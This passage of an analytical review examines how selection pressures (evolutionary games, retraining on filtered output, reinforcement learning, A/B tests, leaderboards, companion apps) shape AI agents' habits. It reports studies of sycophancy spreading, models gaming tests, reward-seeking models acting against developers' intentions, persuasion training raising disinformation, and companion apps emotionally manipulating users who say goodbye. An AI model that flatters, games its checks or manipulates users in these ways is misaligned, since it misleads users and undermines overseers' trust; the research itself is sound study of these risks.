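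Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used this process to study strategies written by GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The method comes from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), which tested older models. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompting styles. Pairs of strategies then played 1,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earned 3 points per round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. The Moran process started with 12 agents and ran 500 times per condition.

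| Start and conditions | Aggressive takeover, neutral benchmark | Aggressive takeover, range over 12 model and prompt combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 aggressive | 33% | 2–27% |
| 4 of 12 aggressive, with errors | 33% | 14–40% |
| 8 of 12 aggressive | 67% | 12–65% |
| 8 of 12 aggressive, with errors | 67% | 52–77% |

Without errors, aggressive agents did worse than chance in every combination. With GPT-5.4 Mini's default strategies, for example, cooperative agents earned 3.00 points per round with one another and 1.07 against aggressive agents. Aggressive agents earned 1.08 against cooperative agents and 1.02 with one another. In an evenly mixed population of 12 agents where each plays every other, a cooperative agent averages 2.26 points and an aggressive one 1.06, so the cooperative agent is about twice as likely to be copied.

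Much of this advantage disappeared when each move had a 10 percent chance of being flipped. Aggressive agents then took over more often than the benchmark in a few combinations, all with Gemini models. This is probably because strategies that punish defection also punish mistakes, so cooperative pairs lose some of their high payoffs.

Zúñiga Bolívar asks whether population size or the copying rule explains why cooperation did better here than in the larger simulations of Willis and colleagues. A simpler explanation is that the games differed. An agent that stops cooperating in a pair punishes only the partner that defected, whereas in an anonymous group of 64 it also punishes the 62 others and barely affects the defector. The pairs also played 50 times as many rounds, so retaliation had much more time to benefit the agents that used it.

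The label "aggressive" can also mislead here. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its strategies, its aggressive agents took over in 23 percent of runs from an even start, up from 2 percent. But these agents averaged 2.43 points per round with one another, much closer to mutual cooperation than to mutual defection. Some of the apparent gain for aggression may therefore come from "aggressive" strategies that had come to cooperate with one another.

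### Fixed strategies and invented payoffs

A program written before the game can respond to other players' moves, but it can't detect that users have begun to copy selfish assistants and propose a rule against doing so. In Willis and colleagues' simulation, users who copy a collective assistant also draw from the same 512 strategies in every generation, so the population can't develop better defenses, such as a mutation that makes collective agents more willing to exclude free riders.

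Experiments with live models are smaller, and their results vary. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* copied and mutated prompts in English, French and Hindi over 100 generations among 50 GPT-4o agents on several kinds of network. Cooperation persisted on every kind, but its stability depended heavily on the network. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents sharing a restaurant bill chose between cheap and expensive meals and imitated one another pairwise. When the experiment assigned no explicit values to punishment, defectors took over the population by the second iteration. The agents followed the strategies they had been given, so the live model added little judgement of its own.

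Live agents may also behave differently in larger groups before any selection. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can strengthen a model's individual biases, create new ones or overturn its preferences, and that these effects vary nonlinearly with group size. If agents become more selfish or more generous because there are more of them, a calculation based on fixed programs will overestimate the effect of copying.

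Willis and colleagues also assume that users see one another's earnings and have no switching costs or brand loyalty, as the paper acknowledges. Real users may also care about an assistant's manners, or stay with a supplier because moving their data is tedious. Both would weaken selection on the scored behaviour, and in the simulations weaker selection usually left more users with the collective attitude.

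Willis and colleagues also chose how much harm a selfish agent suffers from its own behaviour. They give the example of many assistants sharing an online service that slows down when they send too many requests. This resembles their groups of four if an aggressive assistant's own user bears much of the delay, and their groups of 64 if almost all of the delay falls on other people. The operator could estimate how the delay is divided by letting a few randomly chosen assistants send more requests and measuring the extra delay for their own users and for everyone else.

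## What happens when models are retrained on selected output

Retraining changes the model itself, whereas copying a prompt does not. When a developer retrains a model on answers that users or a checker kept, selection acts on the answers, and the new model gives similar answers more often. The number of copies a kind of answer leaves is its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. If the old model gave that kind of answer 10 percent of the time and the new one gives it 20 percent, it has left two copies. Every agent that runs on the new model changes at once, so a habit can become a norm among them without any agent copying another.

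### Picking one answer out of several

Image generators such as Midjourney offer four images per request, and users enlarge the one they like. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, point out that a public dataset used for training, JourneyDB, consists of images that users enlarged. In their model of this practice, the generator produces $K$ answers, and a user picks answer $i$ with probability

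$$\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r_j}},$$

where the reward $r_i$ measures how much the user likes it. The next generator learns to produce answers as often as users picked them.

When $K$ is large, the sum is about the same for every set of answers, so retraining multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r}$ and divides it by the average of $e^{r}$. This is proportional selection with $e^{r}$ as the score. A small $K$ weakens selection, because no answer can become more than $K$ times as common in one round. If users always picked the best of the $K$ answers, each choice would be a tournament of size $K$. A developer who ranks all the answers and retrains on the top half uses truncation.

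Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers flatter the user, and users give those answers twice the weight of the others. In the last two rows of the table, flattering answers always rank above the others.

| Percentage of flattering answers by round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users pick one of two | 10 | 13 | 17 | 21 | 27 |
| Users pick one of four | 10 | 15 | 23 | 32 | 44 |
| Users pick one of very many | 10 | 18 | 31 | 47 | 64 |
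| Developer keeps the top half | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 100 |
| Users always pick the best of four | 10 | 34 | 81 | 100 | 100 |

Users prefer flattery in every row, and it would eventually take over in each one. The selection rule determines how fast it spreads. After three rounds, 21 percent of answers are flattering under the slowest rule and nearly all are under the fastest.

Ferbach and colleagues also connect this process to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a developer trains a model towards a reward fitted to people's preferences and penalises it for moving away from the original model. After $t$ rounds of picking from many answers, an answer's probability is proportional to its original probability times $e^{tr}$, where $r$ is its reward. RLHF gives the same result when the penalty has a weight of $1/t$, so ten rounds match a penalty one tenth as large as one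 round does. Each further round therefore has the same effect as lowering the penalty, even if nobody decides to lower it. The equivalence assumes that preferences stay fixed and that the model can reproduce the picked answers in exactly the right proportions.

### Filtering as reinforcement learning without a stated reward

Corrêa and colleagues tested repeated filtering on planning problems, where a program can check every answer. They gave Qwen3 4B, a small open model, 1,000 tasks in each of three domains: rearranging stacks of blocks (Blocksworld), scheduling the work of Mars rovers (Rovers) and pushing boxes through a maze (Sokoban). After five generations, the number of tasks solved, averaged over three runs, had risen by 196 percent in both Blocksworld and Sokoban and by 401 percent in Rovers. Most of the improvement came in the first three generations. In Blocksworld, the original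 model mostly found plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many of up to 35. The length of the model's reasoning did not change significantly.

The filter keeps only plans that solve the task. If several plans solve the same task, it keeps the shortest, and breaks ties in favor of the plan that took less reasoning. Corrêa and colleagues also tried keeping several plans per task and breaking ties at random, and report, only in a footnote, that these variations worsened performance. This is a rare case of researchers changing the selection rule while keeping the tasks and the checker the same.

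Some of the improvement could be memorization, because each generation attempted the same tasks whose solutions it had trained on. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving each task on each attempt and never gets better at planning. After five rounds it will have found solutions to about 41 percent of the tasks, so a model that reproduced those solutions would score about four times as high as at the start. The longer plans suggest better planning, but rare lucky successes on long tasks would also accumulate. Testing each generation on new tasks would distinguish better planning from memorization.

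Corrêa and colleagues also prove that training on filtered answers is a special case of REINFORCE, a basic method of reinforcement learning. REINFORCE changes a model's weights in the direction

$$\operatorname{E}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right],$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to task $x$, and $R$ is the reward. If $R$ is 1 for answers that pass the filter and 0 for the rest, the failures drop out of the average. What remains is the direction of ordinary training on the answers that passed. Answers saved from earlier generations enter with a weight that corrects for how likely the current model is to produce them.

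People who filter a model's answers are setting a reward, whether or not they know it. In planned reinforcement learning, a developer writes the reward down and can add terms for safety. When the training data are answers that users chose to publish, the reward is whatever led users to publish them. Corrêa and colleagues warn that this unstated reward could work against a model's safety training, and that any bias in the filter could build up over generations.

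The proof supports the warning, but the experiments do not test it, because they used an exact checker as the filter and involved no users. How people filter in practice is also less clear than the argument assumes. People publish answers that worked, but they also post a model's funniest mistakes, and a developer who collects both trains the next model on the mistakes too.

### How retraining reduces variety

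Even without a filter, a model trained repeatedly on its own output can deteriorate, a problem known as model collapse. Part of the cause resembles genetic drift in a small population. A rare kind of answer may be missing from one round's sample by chance, and the next model then has no example of it. Filtering can remove bad answers before they accumulate, but it also reduces variety.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^r$ rises in each round by at least

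$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(e^r)}{e^{r_*}},$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward available at the start. As with proportional selection on any score, improvement depends on variance and uses it up. In the long run the model produces only answers with the highest reward. If several kinds of answer tie for the highest reward, they keep their original proportions.

Mixing in reference data, such as text written by people, prevents the complete loss of lower-ranked answers. Let $q$ be the share of flattering answers in the earlier example, and suppose a fraction $\eta$ of the training data comes from users picking among very many answers. The rest is reference data in which 10 percent of answers flatter. The next share is then

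$$0.1(1-\eta)+\eta\,\frac{2q}{1+q}.$$

With equal parts reference data and selected output, the share settles at 25 percent instead of rising to 100. If reference data make up a tenth of the mixture, it settles at 82 percent. Ferbach and colleagues show more generally that a model retrained on such a mixture stays within a limited distance of the reference data while earning a higher average reward than at the start. Mixing in reference data therefore limits how far users' preferences can move the model, including in directions the developer would welcome.

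These results assume that users' tastes do not change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that tastes move towards whatever the model produces. It cites evidence that biased writing assistants shift their users' opinions and that writing with AI changes people's tone and vocabulary.

Suppose users like two writing styles equally, and a model uses style A 60 percent of the time and style B the rest. In each round, users pick from many answers, and their tastes then move halfway towards the mix of styles they have just seen. The first round of picking changes nothing, but users then begin to prefer style A because they have seen more of it. By the eighth round, the model uses style A 95 percent of the time. If it had started at 40 percent, style B would have become dominant instead. If more than a third of the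 training data comes from a reference set with equal amounts of both styles, the model moves to an even split from either starting point.

Wei and colleagues prove a general version of both results. When all the training data are picked answers, any single answer can become the only one the model gives, with users' tastes fixed on it. With enough reference data, every starting point leads to the same mixture of answers. Their experiments with image generators and GPT-2, an early language model, agreed with the theory.

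The lock-in theorem is narrower than the example suggests. It guarantees lock-in only for an answer that already makes up more than three quarters of the model's output and that users strongly favour. A smaller lead can also decide the outcome, as it does with the two styles, but the theorem doesn't give the conditions for this.

A developer may also train a model on output from other companies' models. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models, each trained on a mixture of real data, its own output and the other's output. If both use enough real data, the pair settles at a single stable point. But increasing the share of user-picked answers in one model's training data can make that model match its own users' preferences less well in the long run. This never happens to a model that trains only on real data and its own output.

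When two models train on each other's output, more picking by one model's users can move that model away from what they want. For example, users of an image generator may favour dramatic pictures, and a captioning model trained on those pictures might write more dramatic captions. If the image generator then trains on these captions, it could learn to exaggerate plain requests, which its users do not want. Whether more picking helps or harms depends on how strongly each model is affected by the other, so a developer can't work out the effect from its own users' choices alone. The proofs cover only small changes near the stable point and make simplifying assumptions about training, but the paper's experiments showed the same kind of reversal.

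### Unscored habits during reinforcement learning

A filter that checks only whether answers are correct can still spread other traits of the answers that pass. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies the Price equation to reinforcement learning to measure such effects. The paper defines an answer's fitness as its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. For a trait visible in the answer itself, the transmission term is zero, because a flattering answer is flattering whichever model produces it. The whole change in the trait therefore comes from its covariance with fitness.

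Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. Each question came with a hint from a user, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The training method, GRPO, compared each answer's reward with the average reward for eight answers to the same question and made the better answers more likely. To measure sycophancy, they tested how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested a different wrong answer.

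| Hints correct in training | Runs in which the model came to follow almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

With four options, a hint that is right a quarter of the time carries no information, which probably explains why the model picked up the habit of following hints only when they were right more often. It could have got more reward by calculating, since it answered 99 percent of the test questions correctly when trained without hints. But a model that follows hints gets some rewards before it has learned arithmetic, and training then pushes it less to learn arithmetic.

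In every condition, the sum of the estimated covariances was within 0.016 of the average measured change in sycophancy, on a scale where 1 means the model follows every wrong hint. In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a larger model during 20 training steps on word problems. Features generally became more active if they had accompanied correct answers before training, and less active if they had accompanied wrong ones. The correlation between the predicted and measured changes was 0.98.

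The close agreement is not very surprising, because the Price equation holds by definition. The experiments mainly show that a modest sample of answers is enough to estimate its terms accurately. Calculating an answer's fitness requires the model from after the training step, and Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a method of accounting, not forecasting. The correlations measured before training come closer to a forecast, since they indicated which way most features would move, though not how far.

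The sycophancy experiment is also an imperfect example of a trait that merely accompanies success, because following a hint that is right three times in four earns rewards directly. Soubki and colleagues had first run a simulation that is a purer example. They made a trait more common among good answers without giving it any effect on the reward. The trait's frequency still rose, and it fell when they made the trait more common among bad answers.

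Soubki and colleagues suggest that developers who find an unwanted habit spreading subtract a penalty for it from the reward. This requires a reliable measure of the habit, because a penalty based on a poor measure would favour answers that show the habit in a form the measure misses.

### Which of two successful habits survives

The runs with hints that were correct half the time had the same reward but ended with opposite habits. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* offers an explanation for such splits. In its model, a program chooses among a few behaviours and adjusts its preference for each in proportion to both how much better than average the behaviour scores and how often the program tries it. If two behaviours score equally well, the one that starts out more common gets larger adjustments, and its lead grows.

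Suppose a model solves a task honestly 20 percent of the time, games the test 10 percent of the time and fails the other 70 percent, and that both kinds of success earn the same reward. If a developer discards the failures and retrains the model until its output matches the remaining attempts, the new model solves the task honestly 67 percent of the time and games the test 33 percent of the time, which is still a ratio of two to one. Under Geodesic's rule with very small steps, the honest share is 92 percent and the gaming share 7 percent by the time failures have fallen to 1 percent. If the starting rates of honest solutions and gaming were swapped, their final shares would be swapped too.

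This doesn't contradict the proof by Corrêa and colleagues, which concerns the direction of an update. Both developers' first updates go in the same direction. One developer then keeps fitting the same batch of answers, while the other collects new answers after every step. Each new batch contains more of whichever behaviour is ahead.

Random sampling can give one behaviour a lead over another. When Geodesic started two equally good behaviours at the same frequency, some simulated runs ended with one and some with the other. Small batches and large steps made the results vary more. A developer who trains a single model therefore can't tell from the outcome whether its habits came from the reward or from early luck.

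If gaming scores higher than honest work, it can eventually replace honest work even in a model that starts out mostly honest. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest work succeeds on 80 percent of tasks and gaming on all of them. A program that rarely games at the start learns to work honestly, but switches to gaming with enough further training. Filtering produces the same result. Each round multiplies the odds of gaming relative to honest work by 1.25, so if gaming makes up 1 percent of successes at the start, it makes up more than half after 21 rounds. A developer who stopped after ten rounds would still find gaming in fewer than one in ten successes.

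Geodesic presents these results as illustrations, not as proof of how language models learn. In the simplest version, each behaviour has its own adjustable number, whereas a language model uses the same weights for all its behaviours, so strengthening one also changes others.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Reasoning about how the grader will score an answer could accompany success on almost any task. Researchers call a model that habitually reasons this way, and acts on it, a reward-seeker. Such a model may behave well as long as good behaviour scores well, but it may also do things the developer did not intend if the grader rewards them.

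Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies, such as reward-seeking, that work across many environments.

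For example, if a developer divides 10,000 attempts equally among 10 environments, the model gets 1,000 attempts at each and can learn a trick that works only there. If the developer divides the same 10,000 attempts among 1,000 environments, the model gets 10 attempts at each, which is too few to learn most tricks of this kind. In both cases, the model can use all 10,000 attempts to learn a strategy that works across environments.

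An earlier mathematical model, *Physics of RL*, describes when this advantage is enough for reward-seeking to take over. The share of attempts that involve reward-seeking grows roughly according to the replicator equation, at a rate that depends on how much better those attempts score. Reward-seeking and the task-specific approach both improve with practice, and some of that improvement transfers to similar environments. On a single task, reward-seeking wins if it starts with an advantage and the task-specific approach improves slowly, or if reward-seeking improves fast enough to catch up. Adding environments helps reward-seeking as long as it transfers at least as well as task-specific skills do. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to take over.

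The model treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that practice at one kind does not improve the other. The post presenting the model calls these assumptions unrealistic. A reader's comment on the post raises the more basic limitation that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks but has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training should favour general skills of every kind, and the argument alone does not establish that it will favour reward-seeking over the harmless ones.

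Experiments have measured whether reward-seeking grows during training, which is a separate question from whether variety causes it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader would reward. Apollo Research concludes that reinforcement learning can produce models that act against their developers' intentions when they believe this will earn more reward.

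In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two results can both be correct, because Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, including how they were trained. A direct test would train copies of one model on either few or many environments, with the same total number of attempts, and compare how often they side with the grader.

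### Training on what wins an audience

Most of these experiments filter for correct answers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, instead trained language models on what persuaded an audience. Their models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Other language models, playing members of the public, chose between competing versions, and El and Zou used these choices for training.

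| Setting | Gain | Change in unscored behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

These increases occurred even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The audience's choices work here like the users' picks in Ferbach and colleagues' model, with persuasiveness as the reward. Nobody scored honesty, so it could fall whenever the more persuasive version of a message was less honest.

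The percentages are relative to the models' behaviour before training, which makes the last row hard to interpret. An increase of 188.6 percent means disinformation almost tripled, but a tripling from 1 percent of posts would matter much less than one from 20 percent. Retraining might also weaken a model's earlier safety training, regardless of what the audience prefers. A control model retrained on the same number of randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change came from retraining alone.

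The simulated audience also chose before any false claim could have consequences. The buyers never received the products, so they could not return them or warn other customers. If sellers' scores included refunds and repeat purchases, the same training method might make deception less common.

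## What commercial deployment shows

Companies already keep, alter and drop AI models according to how they do with users, as measured by ratings, votes on public leaderboards, usage and time spent in an app. These data cover real products on a scale that no experiment can match, but companies change many things at once and publish few of their scores. The best-documented cases also concern how a model treats its users, so they can show which habits a score favours but offer little direct evidence about norms among agents.

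### A new version against the old one

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that before the company updates the model behind ChatGPT, it gives a candidate version to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their usage. This procedure, called an A/B test, resembles a tournament between two agents in which the winner makes up the whole next population. If 55 percent of testers preferred the new version, proportional selection would give it to 55 percent of users, while a release gives it to everyone.

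The likeness is incomplete because people make the final decision and also weigh other evidence. In April 2025, OpenAI had conflicting evidence about an update to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model. The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' response and completed the release on 25 April.

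The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It later called the release "the wrong call".

OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and similar ratings then counted in the A/B test. If people tend to approve of flattery, their ratings would both increase flattery in training and make the result look like an improvement in the test. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model by a different standard.

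OpenAI's explanation of the cause is tentative. The update combined several changes, including ones to memory and to the freshness of the data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It did not report retraining the model without the user feedback, which would have measured how much that feedback contributed.

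The episode also changed the selection rules. OpenAI said that it would now block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability even if the A/B test looked good. This adds a minimum standard to the comparison between versions, so a version that users prefer can still be rejected. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That measure could detect flattery that pleases users at first but misleads them over time, though it takes longer to collect.

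### Retirement and user attachment

Developers also have to decide which old models to keep. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but reversed the decision within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later said it brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes that style as people-pleasing and reports that some users had become attached to the model.

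The first removal of GPT-4o was closer to removal by age than to truncation selection, which retirement looks like, because a newer model had arrived. OpenAI treated GPT-5 in much the same way. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reports that the company announced in November 2025 that it would retire the model in three months. Under such a schedule, user attachment matters because it can win a model an exemption. The strength of some paying customers' feelings is what counted in August 2025, and an average rating would have hidden it.

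The exemption lasted about six months. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. TechRadar's *Time to cancel OpenAI sparks fresh fury by retiring GPT-4o model again* describes renewed protests from users, but this time the company went ahead. Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface, so it remained deployed outside ChatGPT.

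OpenAI said it could now retire GPT-4o because the complaints had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It said these models had improved personalities and let users choose a friendly style or adjust the model's warmth. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* likewise attribute changes in the tone of the later GPT-5.3 Instant to user feedback. Someone who tracked only which models survive would count GPT-4o as a failure and miss that developers gave its successors the trait its users defended.

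It is hard to say how much of the August reversal was due to warmth. OpenAI did not publish the number of complaints or separate users who missed the model's manner from those whose work was interrupted. Suddenly removing a cold but dependable model might also have angered its regular users.

### Usage as a share of the population

Each conversation or task runs a copy of a model, so a model's share of usage is also its share of the agents in operation. If customers move gradually to better models, the market resembles proportional selection, whereas a model that passes a release test replaces the old one at once.

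OpenAI partly determined the 0.1 percent usage share that it cited as a reason for retiring GPT-4o, so the figure is weaker evidence of users abandoning a model in this way than it seems. Thurrott notes that only paying subscribers could select a model at the time, and that some older models required the more expensive plans. If one user in twenty could select GPT-4o and OpenAI's figure covers all users, then about 2 percent of those who could choose it did. People who never open the model menu also stay on the default.

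A marketplace such as OpenRouter, where developers name the model they want for each request, comes closer to free choice. Even there, usage depends on price and speed as well as behaviour. A model that hides its errors could gain share because it is cheap, and the hiding would spread with it. To find out whether buyers select for or against hiding errors, researchers would have to measure it and then compare models of similar price and ability as their shares change.

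### Leaderboards and the best of many variants

Leaderboards give developers a public score to compete for. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one model beats another depends on the gap between their estimated strengths. The formula has the same form as the Fermi rule, but it gives the probability of winning a vote rather than the probability that one agent copies another.

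*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests and found that some companies could test many private variants and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 in one month before it released Llama 4. Keeping one variant out of 27 is very strict truncation selection, and part of the resulting increase in the published score is luck.

To measure how much luck affects a score, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points. If that margin is a 95 percent interval, luck alone would put the highest score among 27 identical copies about 22 points above their true strength.

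Real variants also differ in quality, so choosing the best one brings some genuine improvement. Suppose the true strengths of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the luck in their scores has a standard deviation of 11. The top scorer will then score about 46 points above the average variant, and about 35 of those points will reflect real strength. Singh and colleagues' simulations are hard to use here because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

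Chatbot Arena's organisers publicly disputed the paper's conclusions and said any developer was welcome to submit more models. Singh and colleagues agree that private testing has legitimate uses, but want the organisers to limit the number of variants and publish every score. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and the study grew out of their experience submitting models to it. Anyone could repeat their test with identical copies, so it does not depend on their commercial interest.

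Even an open contest with equal rules would select for whatever wins votes. A company that tests 27 variants can find the one whose answers have the tone and length voters like best. New votes after release would gradually correct any part of its score that came from luck, but the variant would keep the advantage of matching voters' tastes.

High scorers may also gain a self-reinforcing advantage. Companies whose models appear often in the contests collect more prompts from visitors. The most frequently shown Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34 percent of a day's contests, while the maximum for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3 percent. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a test with similar prompts rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but its performance on other tasks improved little. Exposure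 could therefore raise a company's next score without making its models much better for other purposes. Early success also leads to more success in Denrell and Liu's model.

The organisers also decide which models stay. Under their stated policy, they may retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series has two newer members or if more than three providers offer a strictly better model at the same price or less. The first condition removes models by age, and the second by score and price together. In practice, the organisers had nearly stopped entering 205 of 243 public models in contests but officially listed only 47 as retired, so an outsider inferring the selection rule from that list would get it wrong.

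A leaderboard ranks models but doesn't copy them, so it affects the population of agents only if customers choose models by rank or developers build on the winners. Singh and colleagues add that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one customers could use. If a company wins with one variant and sells another, the habits that won the votes may not reach the agents in use.

### What changes when developers copy one another's models

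Copying is easier to observe on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models that others can download and modify. Developers who fine-tune someone else's model usually name the original, so others can trace a model's lineage. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on the site and found that some lineages run to nearly 40 generations.

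Developers choose a parent model for many reasons, such as its size, its licence or the task they have in mind, and they deliberately alter it. The process therefore differs from payoff-biased imitation, although it looks similar because the site displays likes and downloads.

Several traits changed in a consistent direction from parent to child:

| Trait | Direction of change | Extent |
|---|---|---|
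| Licence | From restrictive or commercial terms to permissive or share-alike ones | 15% of copies changed licence; 84% of changes fitted a single ordering |
| Languages | From many to few, and towards English | Large base models list many languages, their descendants one or a handful |
| Documentation | Shorter and more often automatic | The parent's description is about twice as long as the child's |

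The change in licences is the closest of these to the erosion of a norm, although the norm is one that developers hold. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a modified model to pass on the licence too. Yet copies of Gemma models that changed licence most often ended up under the Apache or MIT licence, neither of which contains Gemma's restrictions. Laufer and colleagues infer that the pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. But developers could also produce this pattern through carelessness, by accepting whatever licence their software suggests.

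Siblings also resembled one another more than they resembled their parent. If random copying errors changed two of twenty traits in each child, it would share 18 with its parent but only about 16 with a sibling. Siblings can be more alike only if they tend to change in the same way. Shared software is again a plausible reason, since the descriptions of about 30 percent of derived models mention automatic generation.

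These trends are differences between parent and child models, which the Price equation counts as transmission, though Laufer and colleagues interpret them as responses to environmental pressure. Selection would appear as a difference between the models that developers copy often and those they ignore. For language support, the two may work against each other. Base models with large families tend to support many languages, so developers may be selecting parents with broad support and then narrowing it in the copies. An operator who saw only the narrowing would wrongly conclude that supporting many languages was a handicap.

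The traits in this study come from the labels and descriptions that developers attach to models. A model labelled "English" may also work in French, and the labels don't record whether it reports honestly or cooperates. There is also less independent evidence than the number of models suggests, because many of them share a parent. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 pairs of parent and fine-tuned child but about 120 million pairs of siblings, so the average fine-tuned model has more than a thousand siblings. A single popular base model or upload tool can therefore produce an apparent trend across thousands of models.

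### Companion apps that delay goodbyes

Apps that offer an AI friend or partner earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so their owners have a reason to prefer versions that keep users longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what such apps do when a user says goodbye. They held 200 short conversations on each of six apps, with GPT-4o writing the user's side, and ended each conversation with a farewell.

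On five of the apps, an average of 37.4 percent of replies used emotional manipulation to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies. It focuses on wellbeing, and its owner is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. The contrast fits the idea that commercial incentives favour manipulation, but a single app could differ for many other reasons.

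The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange in an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table shows the results and how common each tactic was among the manipulative replies in the real apps.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Seconds stayed afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
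|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 | 46 |
| Hint at something more to say | 16% | 98 | 43 |
| Pretend to hold the user back | 13% | 63 | 74 |
| Press for an answer | 20% | 55 | 60 |
| Complain that the user is leaving early | 34% | 43 | 48 |
| Claim to need the user | 21% | 42 | 70 |

A developer who selected on session length would favour every tactic over a neutral goodbye. Selecting on whether users come back would probably remove the clinging and the pretended force, since both made people much more inclined to quit. It would not remove the hint, such as "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which kept people in the conversation longest without significantly changing their intention to quit compared with the neutral reply. Replacing a short-term score with a long-term one therefore helps only against manipulation that users resent.

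Extra time was also a poor measure of what people wanted. Among those who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75 percent repeated that they intended to leave, and many were just being polite. Enjoyment did not explain the longer stays, but curiosity explained those that followed the hint.

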